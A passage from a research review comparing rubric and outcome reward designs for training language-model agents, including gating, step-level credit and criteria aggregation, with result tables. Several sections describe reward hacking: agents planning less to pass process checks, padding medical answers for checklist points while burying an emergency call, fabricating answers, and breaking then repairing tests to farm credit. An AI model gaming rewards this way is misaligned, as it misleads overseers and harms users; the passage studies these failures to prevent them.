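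In a second version, the grader compares stretches of five or seven steps instead of single actions. It sees what each stretch led to, whereas it has to judge a single action before the agent executes it. The comparison run selected attempts with the tests alone, and every training set contained 500 attempts. The figures are shares of SWE-bench Verified solved by a 36B model:

| How the training attempts came about | Weaker starting model | Stronger starting model |
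|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 28.0% | 48.0% |
| Tests only | 36.6% | 46.8% |
| Tests, grader picks one of 3 actions | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| Tests, grader picks one of 5 actions | 42.6% | – |
| Tests, grader picks one of 3 seven-step stretches | 40.2% | – |
| Tests, grader picks one of 3 five-step stretches | 40.5% | – |

All four rubric runs beat the tests-only run on the weaker model, and choosing among five candidate actions beat it by 6 points, or 30 tasks. A gap that large would be hard to attribute to the choice of test tasks. With five candidates, the trained model also ran tests in more of its attempts (87.8%, up from 81.7%), made avoidable errors in fewer (27.8%, down from 32.7%), and took fewer steps on average (32.0, down from 35.2). It still rarely reproduced the bug with a script (9.8% of attempts, compared with 6.6%).

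The experiment with the stronger model tests whether a grader can improve a policy that outperforms it. The grader solves 43% of the benchmark on its own, and the policy already solved 48%. The run with the rubric gained 2.6 points over the starting model, while the tests-only run lost 1.2. Huang and colleagues reasonably describe that loss as normal fluctuation, but then the 2.6-point gain is not far outside the normal range either. The error rate did not improve this time.

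These results are hard to interpret mainly because the grader's prompt included the correct patch for each issue, so the grader could favour the action that opened the right file. The paper credits this for some of the gain in efficiency. A grader with the patch but no rubric might have produced much of the same improvement, but there is no such run. The gain may therefore come from the rubric, the patch, or both.

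### A plan score multiplied by an answer score

The clearest experiment on gating involves agents that use unfamiliar tools rather than fix software. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to search a large library for suitable tools, plan how to combine them, and call several at once where possible. To book the trip to Vienna, such an agent would first need to find a flight search tool and a booking tool. Its plan would list both and state that booking needs a flight number from the search.

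Programs score each plan and its execution with four checks:

- **Tools:** the agent's searches returned every tool that the plan lists. If not, the whole phase scores zero.
- **Dependencies:** the plan states correctly which tools need the output of others.
- **Order:** the planned sequence respects those dependencies.
- **Execution:** the agent carried out the plan. This is a fraction, the share of planned tools that ran successfully once their inputs were ready.

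With $l_1$ to $l_4$ for the four results, the process score is

$$P = g \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{phases}} l_1\,(0.1 + 0.2\,l_2 + 0.2\,l_3 + 0.5\,l_4)$$

where $n$ is the number of phases in which the agent executes tools. The gate $g$ depends on the final answer. For some tasks, a program scores the answer. For the rest, an LLM grader reads the task, the tool outputs and the answer, and decides three things: whether the answer delivers everything the user asked for (quality), whether the tool outputs support its claims (faithfulness), and whether those outputs were sufficient for the task (utility). A partial yes counts as no. The verdicts determine an answer score $a$, and clipping it to the range from 0 to 1 gives the gate:

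| Verdicts | Answer score $a$ | Gate $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all three | 1.5 | 1 |
| Faithful, but either incomplete or short of evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enough evidence, but unsupported claims | 0 | 0 |
| Too little evidence, and not both complete and faithful | −0.5 | 0 |

One failed verdict therefore caps the answer score at 0.5, and unsupported claims cap it at zero. This makes $g$ a soft gate with three possible values and makes the process score a product. Programs check the process and a language model mostly judges success, which reverses the usual roles.

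Under the last row, an agent whose tools fail gets −0.5 whether it honestly reports the failure or invents a complete answer. Inventing an answer despite having enough evidence gets 0, which is better than an honest report of failure. The grader is explicitly instructed not to count such a report as completing the task. That is fair as a measure of success, but it gives the agent no reason to be honest when its tools fail.

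The process score is one of three parts of the reward. The trajectory score $T$ adds $a$ to partial credit for tools on a reference list, up to 0.1 for finding them and 0.4 for calling them successfully. The format score $F$ is the average over steps of two checks, one of the output's structure and one of whether the agent wrote a plan when it should have. As in GDPO, each part has its own normalization within the group, written $\hat{\ }$ here, before they enter the advantage:

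$$A = \hat T + 0.5\,\hat P + 0.25\,\hat F$$

Yue and colleagues removed one element at a time. ToolBench has 765 tasks, and GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training reward, judged success on it. API-Bank has a programmatic scorer but only 50 tasks, so each task is worth 2 points:

| Training | ToolBench | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 31.9% | 20% |
| Full reward | 49.7% | 24% |
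| Process score without its gate | 40.6% | 20% |
| No process score | 44.6% | 18% |
| No format score | 44.2% | 14% |
| Same parts, added before normalization | 47.0% | 14% |

On ToolBench, adding the process score without the gate gave worse results than leaving it out. This is probably because the checks cover only the dependencies among the tools listed in the plan, so the agent can choose what is checked. For the Vienna trip, an agent could list only the flight search, call it once, and get full marks for its plan without booking anything. With the gate, that plan gets no reward unless the answer is at least partly acceptable.

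Gating protects the process score, but it also raises the weight on success, which could account for some of the 5-point gain over the run without a process score. If every plan in a group scores about 0.8, the gated process scores are about 0.8 times the gate, and normalization removes the common factor, leaving mostly a second copy of the answer score. A run with no process score and a higher weight on $a$ would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra weight. The harm done by the ungated score can't be explained this way, because the answer score had the same weight in both runs.

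The last row of the table shows the effect of adding the reward components before normalizing, as in ordinary GRPO, instead of normalizing each one separately. Success on ToolBench fell by 2.6 points, although the agent called or found more of the reference tools (46.5% compared with 42.5%). This fits the concern that an easier component can crowd out a harder one.

No run was trained on task success alone, since even the run without a process score kept the format score and the credit for reference tools. The gate also depends on a grader that makes mistakes. In a check of 100 trajectories, the grader agreed with human annotators on 89% of verdicts on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility. If its errors were independent, it would match the annotators on all three verdicts only 60% of the time, although a wrong verdict does not always change the score.

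### The missing comparison of sum and product

None of these studies trained the same agent with the same success signal and rubric, once adding the two and once multiplying them. The two experiments that removed a gate come closest. Both support keeping the gate, though different problems appeared without it.

In Gated Reward Accumulation, step rewards in the ungated sum could grow with the length of the attempt until they exceeded the reward for a correct patch. A sum like the one in *SWE-TRACE* cannot fail in that way, because the process score adds at most $1-\gamma$ to a failed attempt's reward. The collapse is therefore evidence against unlimited step rewards, but it is little evidence against a sum with a sensible weight.

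The ungated run in *ParaAgent* is stronger evidence for gating. Its process score ranged only from 0 to 1 and had half the weight of the trajectory score, but it still did harm because the agent could make the checks easier by planning less. The rubrics in *SWE-TRACE* make this harder, because they name the relevant files and functions independently of what the agent decides to do. Whether a process score needs a gate probably depends on how easily an agent can earn it without making progress.

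A useful experiment for software agents would train the same checkpoint with the same rubric, once on the sum used as the reward in *SWE-TRACE* and once on a bounded product, $s\,(1-k+k\,c)$, where $s$ is the success signal, $c$ is the rubric score and $k$ sets the rubric's weight. Both rewards rank successful attempts by their process, but only the sum also ranks failed ones. The 4B model fails on about six issues in ten, so this difference could matter a great deal. If the sum did better, the agent would be learning from the rubric scores of failed attempts. If the two did equally well, developers could use the product, which requires rubric grading only for successful attempts.

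## Training experiments that give rubric credit to single steps

A software agent may take a hundred steps before it submits a patch, and basic GRPO gives them all the same advantage. If the patch fails, training discourages the step that found the right file as much as the edit that broke the code. These errors average out over many rollouts, since useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, but running that many takes a lot of compute.

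Grading each step separately would provide the missing information directly, but it takes many more judgments per attempt, and a wrong judgment applies in full to its step. CM2's checklist reward collapsed under step-level credit, while papers on four other methods from 2026 report gains from it. Those four methods differ mainly in what judges the steps and how much damage a wrong judgment can do.

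### Scores that must add up to the final reward

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions that need several facts, such as the founding year of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. At each step, the agent either searches or submits an answer, and only an answer that matches the reference earns a reward of 1. A second language model, the rubric model, reads each action and everything before it. It writes three criteria for that action and scores the action from −1 to 1 on each. The average is the step's score $s_t$.

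Nobody has to supply correct marks for single steps, because the scores only have to add up to the final reward $R$:

$$\sum_t s_t = R$$

In a preparatory stage, GPT-5.4 wrote criteria and scores for sample attempts, and a program adjusted the scores to meet this constraint exactly. During reinforcement learning, the rubric model continued training to reduce the squared difference between the constraint's two sides.

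The constraint ties process credit to success without a gate by making the step credits sum to 1 in a successful attempt and 0 in a failed one. A good search in a failed attempt can still earn credit, but other steps must lose the same amount in total.

Here is a five-step attempt with a final reward of 1, using invented scores:

| Step | One reward for the attempt | Score $s_t$ | Sum of scores from this step on |
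|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for Tokarev and finds Moscow State University | 1 | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2. Repeats the search | 1 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3. Searches for the university's location | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4. Searches for its founding year | 1 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5. Answers "1755" | 1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |

The scores separate the useful steps from the wasted ones, but for training ARCO uses the last column, so that an action also gets credit for what it made possible later. It then subtracts the batch average for actions at the same position, such as all second searches or all final actions.

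This removes most of the step-by-step information. If the scores add up exactly, the sum from step $t$ on is

$$G_t = R - \sum_{k<t} s_k$$

and the step's own score has dropped out. Step 2 gets 0.7 because step 1 has already used 0.3 of the total. Had the rubric model given step 2 a score of +0.2 and lowered a later score to compensate, step 2 would still get 0.7. The scores of earlier steps only shift the baseline, much as in potential-based shaping, and the current action can't change them. On average, then, the update favours roughly the same behaviour as the final reward alone. It may still learn faster, since a better baseline reduces noise.

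In practice the constraint holds only approximately, because the rubric model lacks information about whether an answer is right. With Qwen3-4B on the HotpotQA questions, final answers scored 0.33 higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, and each search scored 0.07 higher. With at most three searches, the total difference is roughly 0.5, whereas an exact constraint would make it 1. The rubric model's assessment of a step therefore affects that step's credit only to the extent that the constraint fails.

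The search scores are also weak predictors of success. A search from a successful attempt outscored one from a failed attempt 58% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%, compared with 82% to 87% for final answers. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the constraint, which fixes the total but not how it is divided among the steps.

The experiments used two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of 500 questions. ARCO beat the better of two methods that train on the final reward alone in all six combinations, by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points (7 to 14 questions). Six small gains in the same direction are more convincing than one, although each figure comes from the run's best checkpoint on the development questions.

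No run removed only the step credit. The closest run kept the step scores but dropped the written criteria, and it reached 39.8% on HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B. The full method reached 42.8%, and the better of the two methods without step scores reached 41.0%. So step scores alone didn't help there, and the written criteria seem to account for the full method's gain. A rubric model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 4 billion.

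### Programs that check what each action changed

Using a program to judge the steps removes grader noise, because a program gives the same verdict on the same evidence every time, though that verdict can still be wrong. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind CM2) used GPT-5.6 Sol to write 15 yes-or-no checks for each benchmark before training. Five detect new information relevant to the task, five detect completed operations, and five detect invalid actions. Code fills in the details of each task, such as the object the agent has to heat, and compares the situation before and after every action, so no language model grades anything during training.

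The method is meant for policies that rarely succeed. In a test of Qwen2.5-1.5B early in training, 96.5% of rollouts failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Human annotators and a language model still found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts, but they counted any validly executed action as a useful signal.

Each step's reward has two parts:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,r^{\text{F}}_t + \lambda\,r^{\text{B}}_t, \qquad \lambda = 0.8$$

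The foundational part $r^{\text{F}}$ gives credit for every check the step satisfies and subtracts credit for invalid actions. The breakthrough part $r^{\text{B}}$ gives credit only the first time a check holds in an attempt, which limits what an agent can gain by repeating itself. It is the change in a potential, defined as the share of the checklist covered so far. But the agent keeps this reward at the end of the attempt, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping does not apply.

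For each step, the method adds up the discounted rewards from that step on, including the final outcome, and compares the total with those of other steps taken from a similar state. This comparison gives the step's advantage, which the method adds to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt. The rewards from the checks are not gated on success, so they provide the whole signal when every attempt in a group fails.

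The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs. GiGPO makes the same comparison between similar states but uses only the outcome, which makes it the best available control:

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
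| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

The checks added 4 to 13 points over GiGPO. The average gain on seven question-answering benchmarks was smaller, at 3.3 points for a 3B model and 1.2 for a 7B model. GraphGPO also uses no rubric. It merges the rollouts into one map of states and credits a step for bringing the agent closer to a successful end. It nearly matches TRCA on ALFWorld, so step credit can provide much of its benefit without criteria once some attempts succeed.

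Zhang and colleagues show the effect of removing either part of the reward only as training curves, in which removing the breakthrough part does more harm. One figure is available from their test of different values for $\lambda$, where setting $\lambda = 1$ removed the foundational part and lowered the 1.5B model's success on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%. This setting also removes the deduction for invalid actions, so some of the foundational part's benefit may come from teaching a small model to issue valid commands.

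Software agents come with a ready-made set of checks in the project's tests. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 bug-fixing tasks and measured progress with a potential:

$$\Phi = 0.05\,v + 0.2\,\big(p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b\big)$$

Here $v$ is the share of the relevant files that the agent has seen, $p$ is the share of the failing tests that now pass, and $b$ is the share of previously passing tests that now fail. Each step's reward is the change in $\Phi$. A second sandbox repeats every edit and runs the tests while the agent keeps working, so the measurement delays a rollout by about two seconds on average.

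The design borrows from potential-based shaping but does not keep its guarantee. A step receives its own change in potential plus 20% of all later changes, discounted by a further 10% per step. If later changes counted in full, without a discount, the step's own effect would cancel, as it does in ARCO. Here, an edit that breaks a test loses credit even if the next edit repairs it, because only 18% of the repair counts towards the first edit. Cui and colleagues add this credit, and a penalty for malformed output, to the advantage from the final test result.

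They also ran the same training without the milestone credit, which is the cleanest test of step credit in any of the four studies:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per attempt (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |
| No credit for files | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87 |
| No credit for tests | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96 |
| No milestone credit | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |

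The gain of more than 4 points on both benchmarks is substantial, but part of it may come from extra information, because the milestones reveal which files matter and which tests the agent has already fixed. The two runs also differed in how they rewarded attempts that passed the tests but ran into the turn or context limit. The full method gave these attempts less reward the longer the agent had continued after fixing the bug, while the comparison run gave them a flat 0.6. This difference could account for some of the drop in turns.

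The study also independently tests SWE-TRACE, whose rubric reward scores the whole attempt. In a reimplementation with a different grader, training with that reward reached 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for GRPO with test results as the reward. This 2.3-point gain is close to the original gain of 2.4 to 2.7 points.

For agents that write whole repositories, the potential is the number of passing tests, and a single step can gain credit for at most 3 tests or lose credit for at most 6. An agent can exploit these limits by breaking ten tests in one edit, which loses credit for 6, and then repairing them over four edits, which earns credit for all 10.

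### Moving one attempt's credit between its steps

*DRACO* has neither a success signal nor a separate reward for each step. GPT-5.4 reads each finished attempt and marks every criterion as passed, failed or not applicable. The reward is the number of passes minus the number of failures, divided by their total, and GRPO turns it into one advantage $A$ per attempt. For each criterion, the grader also names the steps responsible for the verdict. The method uses these citations to divide $A$ among the steps:

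1. Compute each step's quality $Q_j$, the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps.
2. Give each step a weight $w_j$, which is $Q_j$ if $A$ is positive and $1-Q_j$ if it is negative.
3. Give every token in step $j$ the advantage

$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ is the number in all steps together.

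Suppose the five steps of the Tokarev attempt are equally long, the attempt has an advantage of +1, and the first four steps have qualities of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. No criterion cites the fifth step, so it gets the average of the other four, 0.625. The steps then receive +1.6, 0, +0.8, +1.6 and +1.0, which add up to 5, the same total as if each had received +1. With an advantage of −1, they would receive 0, −2.67, −1.33, 0 and −1.0. A wrong citation can move credit to the wrong step, but it can't make a step's credit negative in an attempt that did better than its group.

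The policy was Qwen3.6-27B, trained on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 functions. Four runs combined two kinds of rubric with and without step credit. The fixed rubric has 21 criteria for all tasks. The dynamic one has criteria drawn from each task's own rollouts, and it drops any criterion that every rollout in the group passes. The table gives success rates:

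| Training | AppWorld, standard | AppWorld, harder | τ-bench, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Test result as reward | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Dynamic rubric | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| Dynamic rubric, step credit | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

With the dynamic rubric, step credit added 3.2, 2.2 and 0.7 points on the three sets of tasks. With the fixed rubric, it added 0.8 points on the standard tasks and lowered scores by about a point on each of the other two sets. This is probably because the policy soon satisfied nearly all of the fixed criteria, which left few failures to trace to a step. Only 5.5% of the applicable verdicts on the fixed criteria were failures, compared with 26.7% for the dynamic criteria. Most dynamic criteria also concern a single task,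 such as whether the agent approved payment requests only from coworkers and friends, which makes the step responsible for a failure easier to identify.

These differences are small for results from single training runs. The reported spread covers repeated tests and neighbouring checkpoints, but not variation between training runs. Random rewards alone raised success on the standard tasks to 74.0%, so training can shift the score by several points without any useful signal. The paper also acknowledges that better final scores don't prove that credit reached the right steps.

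### Why these methods did not collapse

Long trajectories probably don't explain CM2's collapse. ARCO's agents took at most seven steps, but SWE-MILE's took about 80 turns per attempt in testing and still benefited from step credit. A more relevant difference is that a language model simulated many of the tool outputs in CM2. The other four methods trained agents in programmed environments, where at least the consequences of an action were reliable.

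The grader probably matters too. TRCA and SWE-MILE grade with programs, which avoids grading noise, and they gain the most from step credit. The grader in *DRACO* was much stronger than CM2's 30B model and judged each attempt with hindsight, whereas CM2's grader checked the criteria after every step. But a weak grader does not always cause a collapse. When the policy in *DRACO* graded its own attempts, still with step credit, it reached 81.1% on the standard AppWorld tasks, 4.2 points lower than with GPT-5.4 as the grader but far above the untrained model.

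Normalization, in the narrow sense of dividing by a group's standard deviation, also doesn't distinguish the successful methods from CM2's step-level version. TRCA divides by the spread among similar states and still improved, while CM2's reported settings replaced the standard deviation with 1. The four successful methods all anchor the step credit in some way. ARCO ties its scores to the outcome, TRCA and SWE-MILE keep the outcome's own advantage alongside the step credit, and DRACO fixes each attempt's total and sign. CM2's step-level version had no anchor, so a false verdict could directly discourage a good step in a good attempt. This is the most plausible explanation for the difference, but it hasn't been tested. Training with CM2's grader and DRACO's way of dividing credit would test it.

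The length of training makes these results harder to compare, because CM2's step-level run rose faster than the others before it collapsed. DRACO averages the last three checkpoints of a 100-update run, so a collapse within that time would have lowered its scores. SWE-MILE's success rate on SWE-bench Pro kept rising overall during training. ARCO reports the best checkpoint of each run, and CM2's step-level run might also have looked successful if measured that way.

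## Comparisons of ways to aggregate the same criteria

The cleanest way to compare adding verdicts with multiplying them is to change only how they are combined into a reward, keeping the criteria, training questions and grader the same. Five studies come close to this, to varying degrees. All five trained models to write single answers without tools, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

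### The medical answer that buries the emergency call

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) begins with a model, trained with a weighted sum of checklist items, that tells a user to call 911 after 2,165 characters of other advice. The paper measures the harm from this training and introduces ProRubric, a method that regroups the criteria to reduce it.

The experiment trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, most of which had 20 to 30 criteria each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a different model from the training grader, then scored answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses criteria written for each question, so it resembles the training reward. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training. One criterion is whether an emergency referral is clear or obscured by other text.

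Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. In a repeat with saved checkpoints, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 updates, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

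The size of the fall depends heavily on the evaluator. It was 8 points instead of 28 when the evaluator was a model from the same family as the training grader. But two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the medical answers from before training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

The reason is visible in the reward even before training. The paper edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 100 points:

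| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criteria are summed, a policy can drop the most important advice, mention one more item, and still score more than 6 points higher. A reminder to stay hydrated may add as many points as a correct decision about urgency and is much easier to produce.

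### Regrouping criteria so that they must hold together

ProRubric divides each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. A group counts only if all its criteria hold:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $W_k$ is the group's total weight. The formula multiplies within each group and sums across groups.

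Suppose ten equally weighted criteria fall into groups of four, three and three. An answer that misses only the emergency referral scores 0.9 under the plain sum and 0.7 with grouping, because the referral's group of three then earns nothing. Adding the hydration reminder earns 0.1 under the sum, but nothing with grouping if its group is still incomplete. However, an answer without the referral can still compensate with points from the other two groups.

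ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause. This is a veto, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. To separate the grouping from the rewriting, the paper trained another policy on the original criteria, word for word, in the same groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had formed the groups and written the paragraphs, so it later scored answers trained on its own rubrics. In one run with groups and paragraphs from another model, appropriateness changed by less than two points. These are the main medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs:

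| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, 0 to 3 points per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
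| ProRubric, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third. Tests in the same set-up gave little support to the usual alternative explanations. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. When critical criteria had triple weight and formatting and duplicate criteria had none, appropriateness was 25.3. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but mainly because it kept the policy from learning much.

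These results are good evidence against summing many small verdicts, but weaker evidence for multiplication, because two of the best rewards in the table have no hard gate. One is a single overall mark from 1 to 10 (the implicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues), and the other gives partial credit for each group. The paper does not claim that the hard version is better. In all the successful rewards, no criterion earns points on its own.

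The grouped run changed the grading as well as the arithmetic. The grader was told that everything in a group must hold, and it returned one verdict per group instead of separate verdicts to be multiplied. A grader that reads eight criteria together may overlook a trivial omission that would have failed the group under a strict gate. A stricter test would multiply the per-criterion verdicts from the weighted-sum run in code.

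The table of edits suggests that grouping helped mostly by removing the reward for low-effort additions. It hardly changed the penalty for deleting the most important advice, which stayed below one point, because a group that already misses another criterion scores zero with or without that advice. This all-or-nothing scoring can also weaken the training signal. With all the criteria in one group, rewards were identical within about two thirds of the rollout groups, so GRPO could learn nothing from them.

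Missing criteria were part of the problem too. Researchers at Scale AI, whose experiments a later section covers, had attributed a similar reversal to rubrics that leave out important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this, but one of its own experiments partly supports it. Adding one criterion to the weighted sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The criterion was that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The paper doesn't count it as part of the method because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. But a developer has no reason to leave it out, and combining it with ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1.

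No reinforcement learning run in the table reached the original model's appropriateness score, but ordinary fine-tuning exceeded it. Each training answer was the best of six by rubric score. The fine-tuned policy scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench coverage, although its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points. Still, the same kind of criteria caused far less trouble when they selected training answers than when they formed a reward that the policy could keep optimizing.

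The pattern was weaker outside medicine. On a broader measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lost 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but gained 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only 2.6 points. Most scientific criteria require a derivation, so a policy cannot meet them by mentioning a term, but it can still earn points by adding correct material that nobody asked for. The equivalent for an agent would be unnecessary searches and confirmations, and how much harm they do depends on the task and the step limit.

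### Essential criteria and vetoes

ProRubric lets every group contribute to the score. A stricter design makes some criteria essential, so that failing one removes the entire reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used this rule to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images. Their reward is

$$R = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k s_k$$

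where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Each mask is 0 or 1. The format mask is a veto on repetition loops and on mixing languages. The content mask is 0 in either of two cases:

- The answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion.
- It scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more essential criteria.

All other criteria are additional and affect only the weighted sum. Take an invented question about a photographed receipt that asks for the total and the date. Both are essential, with weights of 0.3 each. The shop's name and the method of payment are additional, with weights of 0.2 each:

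| Answer | Total | Date | Shop | Payment | Weighted sum | Content mask | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Q | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The mask prevents the shop and payment details from making up for the wrong date in S. They can still make up for the partly right date in Q, which scores higher than P even though P answered both questions perfectly. A developer who wants the essential criteria to take priority in every case needs to give the additional criteria smaller weights.

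Another step makes the gate depend on the other answers in the group. Before applying the mask, the method stretches each criterion's scores within the group to make small differences easier to see. If all the scores are at or above a threshold and at least one exceeds it, the method spreads them from 0.5 to 1. If some are above it and some below, it spreads them from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, raw scores of 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.5 and 1, and both answers pass. If a third answer scores 0.45, the 0.6 becomes 0.33, which fails. An answer can therefore lose its whole reward because another answer in the group was worse. This only affects criteria with finely graded scores, such as the similarity between two texts, but it is hard to reconcile with treating those criteria as fixed requirements.

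Yu and colleagues reduce grading errors by using programs wherever they can. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. The language model scores the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. The language model never sees the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it.

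Their ablation tests these precautions. They wrote 1,000 faulty answers and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit:

| Grader | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Grader sees the correct values | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program comparing values | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

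Accuracy on ordinary answers was between 94.6% and 95.3% in all four cases, so testing on ordinary answers alone would not have revealed the difference. The adversarial answers used tricks such as replacing the answer with an impressive technical description. Even the full method gave undeserved credit for nearly a fifth of these. In training, each such error on an essential criterion can let a wrong answer through the gate.

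The rubrics have only about three criteria per question, which makes a gate more practical. The grader was 95% accurate per criterion and got every criterion right for 87% of answers. With 25 criteria and the same accuracy, it would get every criterion right for only 28% of answers if its errors were independent.

The full method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points across three training sets, compared with training on the final answer alone. For both methods, Yu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks. The two methods differ in the criteria, the stretching of scores and the mask, so the comparison does not show how much the mask contributed.

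### Soft gates between dependent criteria

Under multiplicative gating, failing an essential criterion cancels all credit, although many failures should cancel only the credit that depends on them. For example, if an answer misstates the facts, credit for citing evidence for them makes little sense, but credit for clear structure may still be fair. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "false credit propagation" for cases where a criterion earns points without the condition that makes it meaningful. Penalties can go wrong in the same way. An answer that contains no medical advice should not lose points for lacking a medical disclaimer.

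CM2 handled this problem for agents with a hard rule, under which a criterion earns nothing until its prerequisites hold. The method of Lv and colleagues, GEAR, is a soft version. Before training, a language model draws a graph for each rubric, with arrows from conditions (parents) to the criteria that depend on them (children). Each arrow has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the child's credit that survives if the parent fails:

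- 0.6 for a weak prerequisite
- 0.2 for a strong prerequisite
- 0 for a condition that determines whether the child applies at all

The grader gives each criterion a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that the criterion holds. Working from the top of the graph down, it then adjusts each score for the criterion's parents:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

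A criterion without parents keeps its own score. The reward is the expected weighted total, $\sum_i w_i q_i$, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If every $\lambda$ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. If every $\lambda$ is 0 and the verdicts are yes or no, the parents act as hard gates.

For a child with a score of 0.9 and one strong prerequisite, the three rules give these results. The hard gate here opens when the parent scores at least 0.5:

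| Parent's score | Sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A tiny change in the parent's score moves the hard-gated credit from 0 to 0.90 but changes GEAR's credit by only about 0.01. GEAR is therefore much less sensitive to grader noise, though it still gives some unearned credit.

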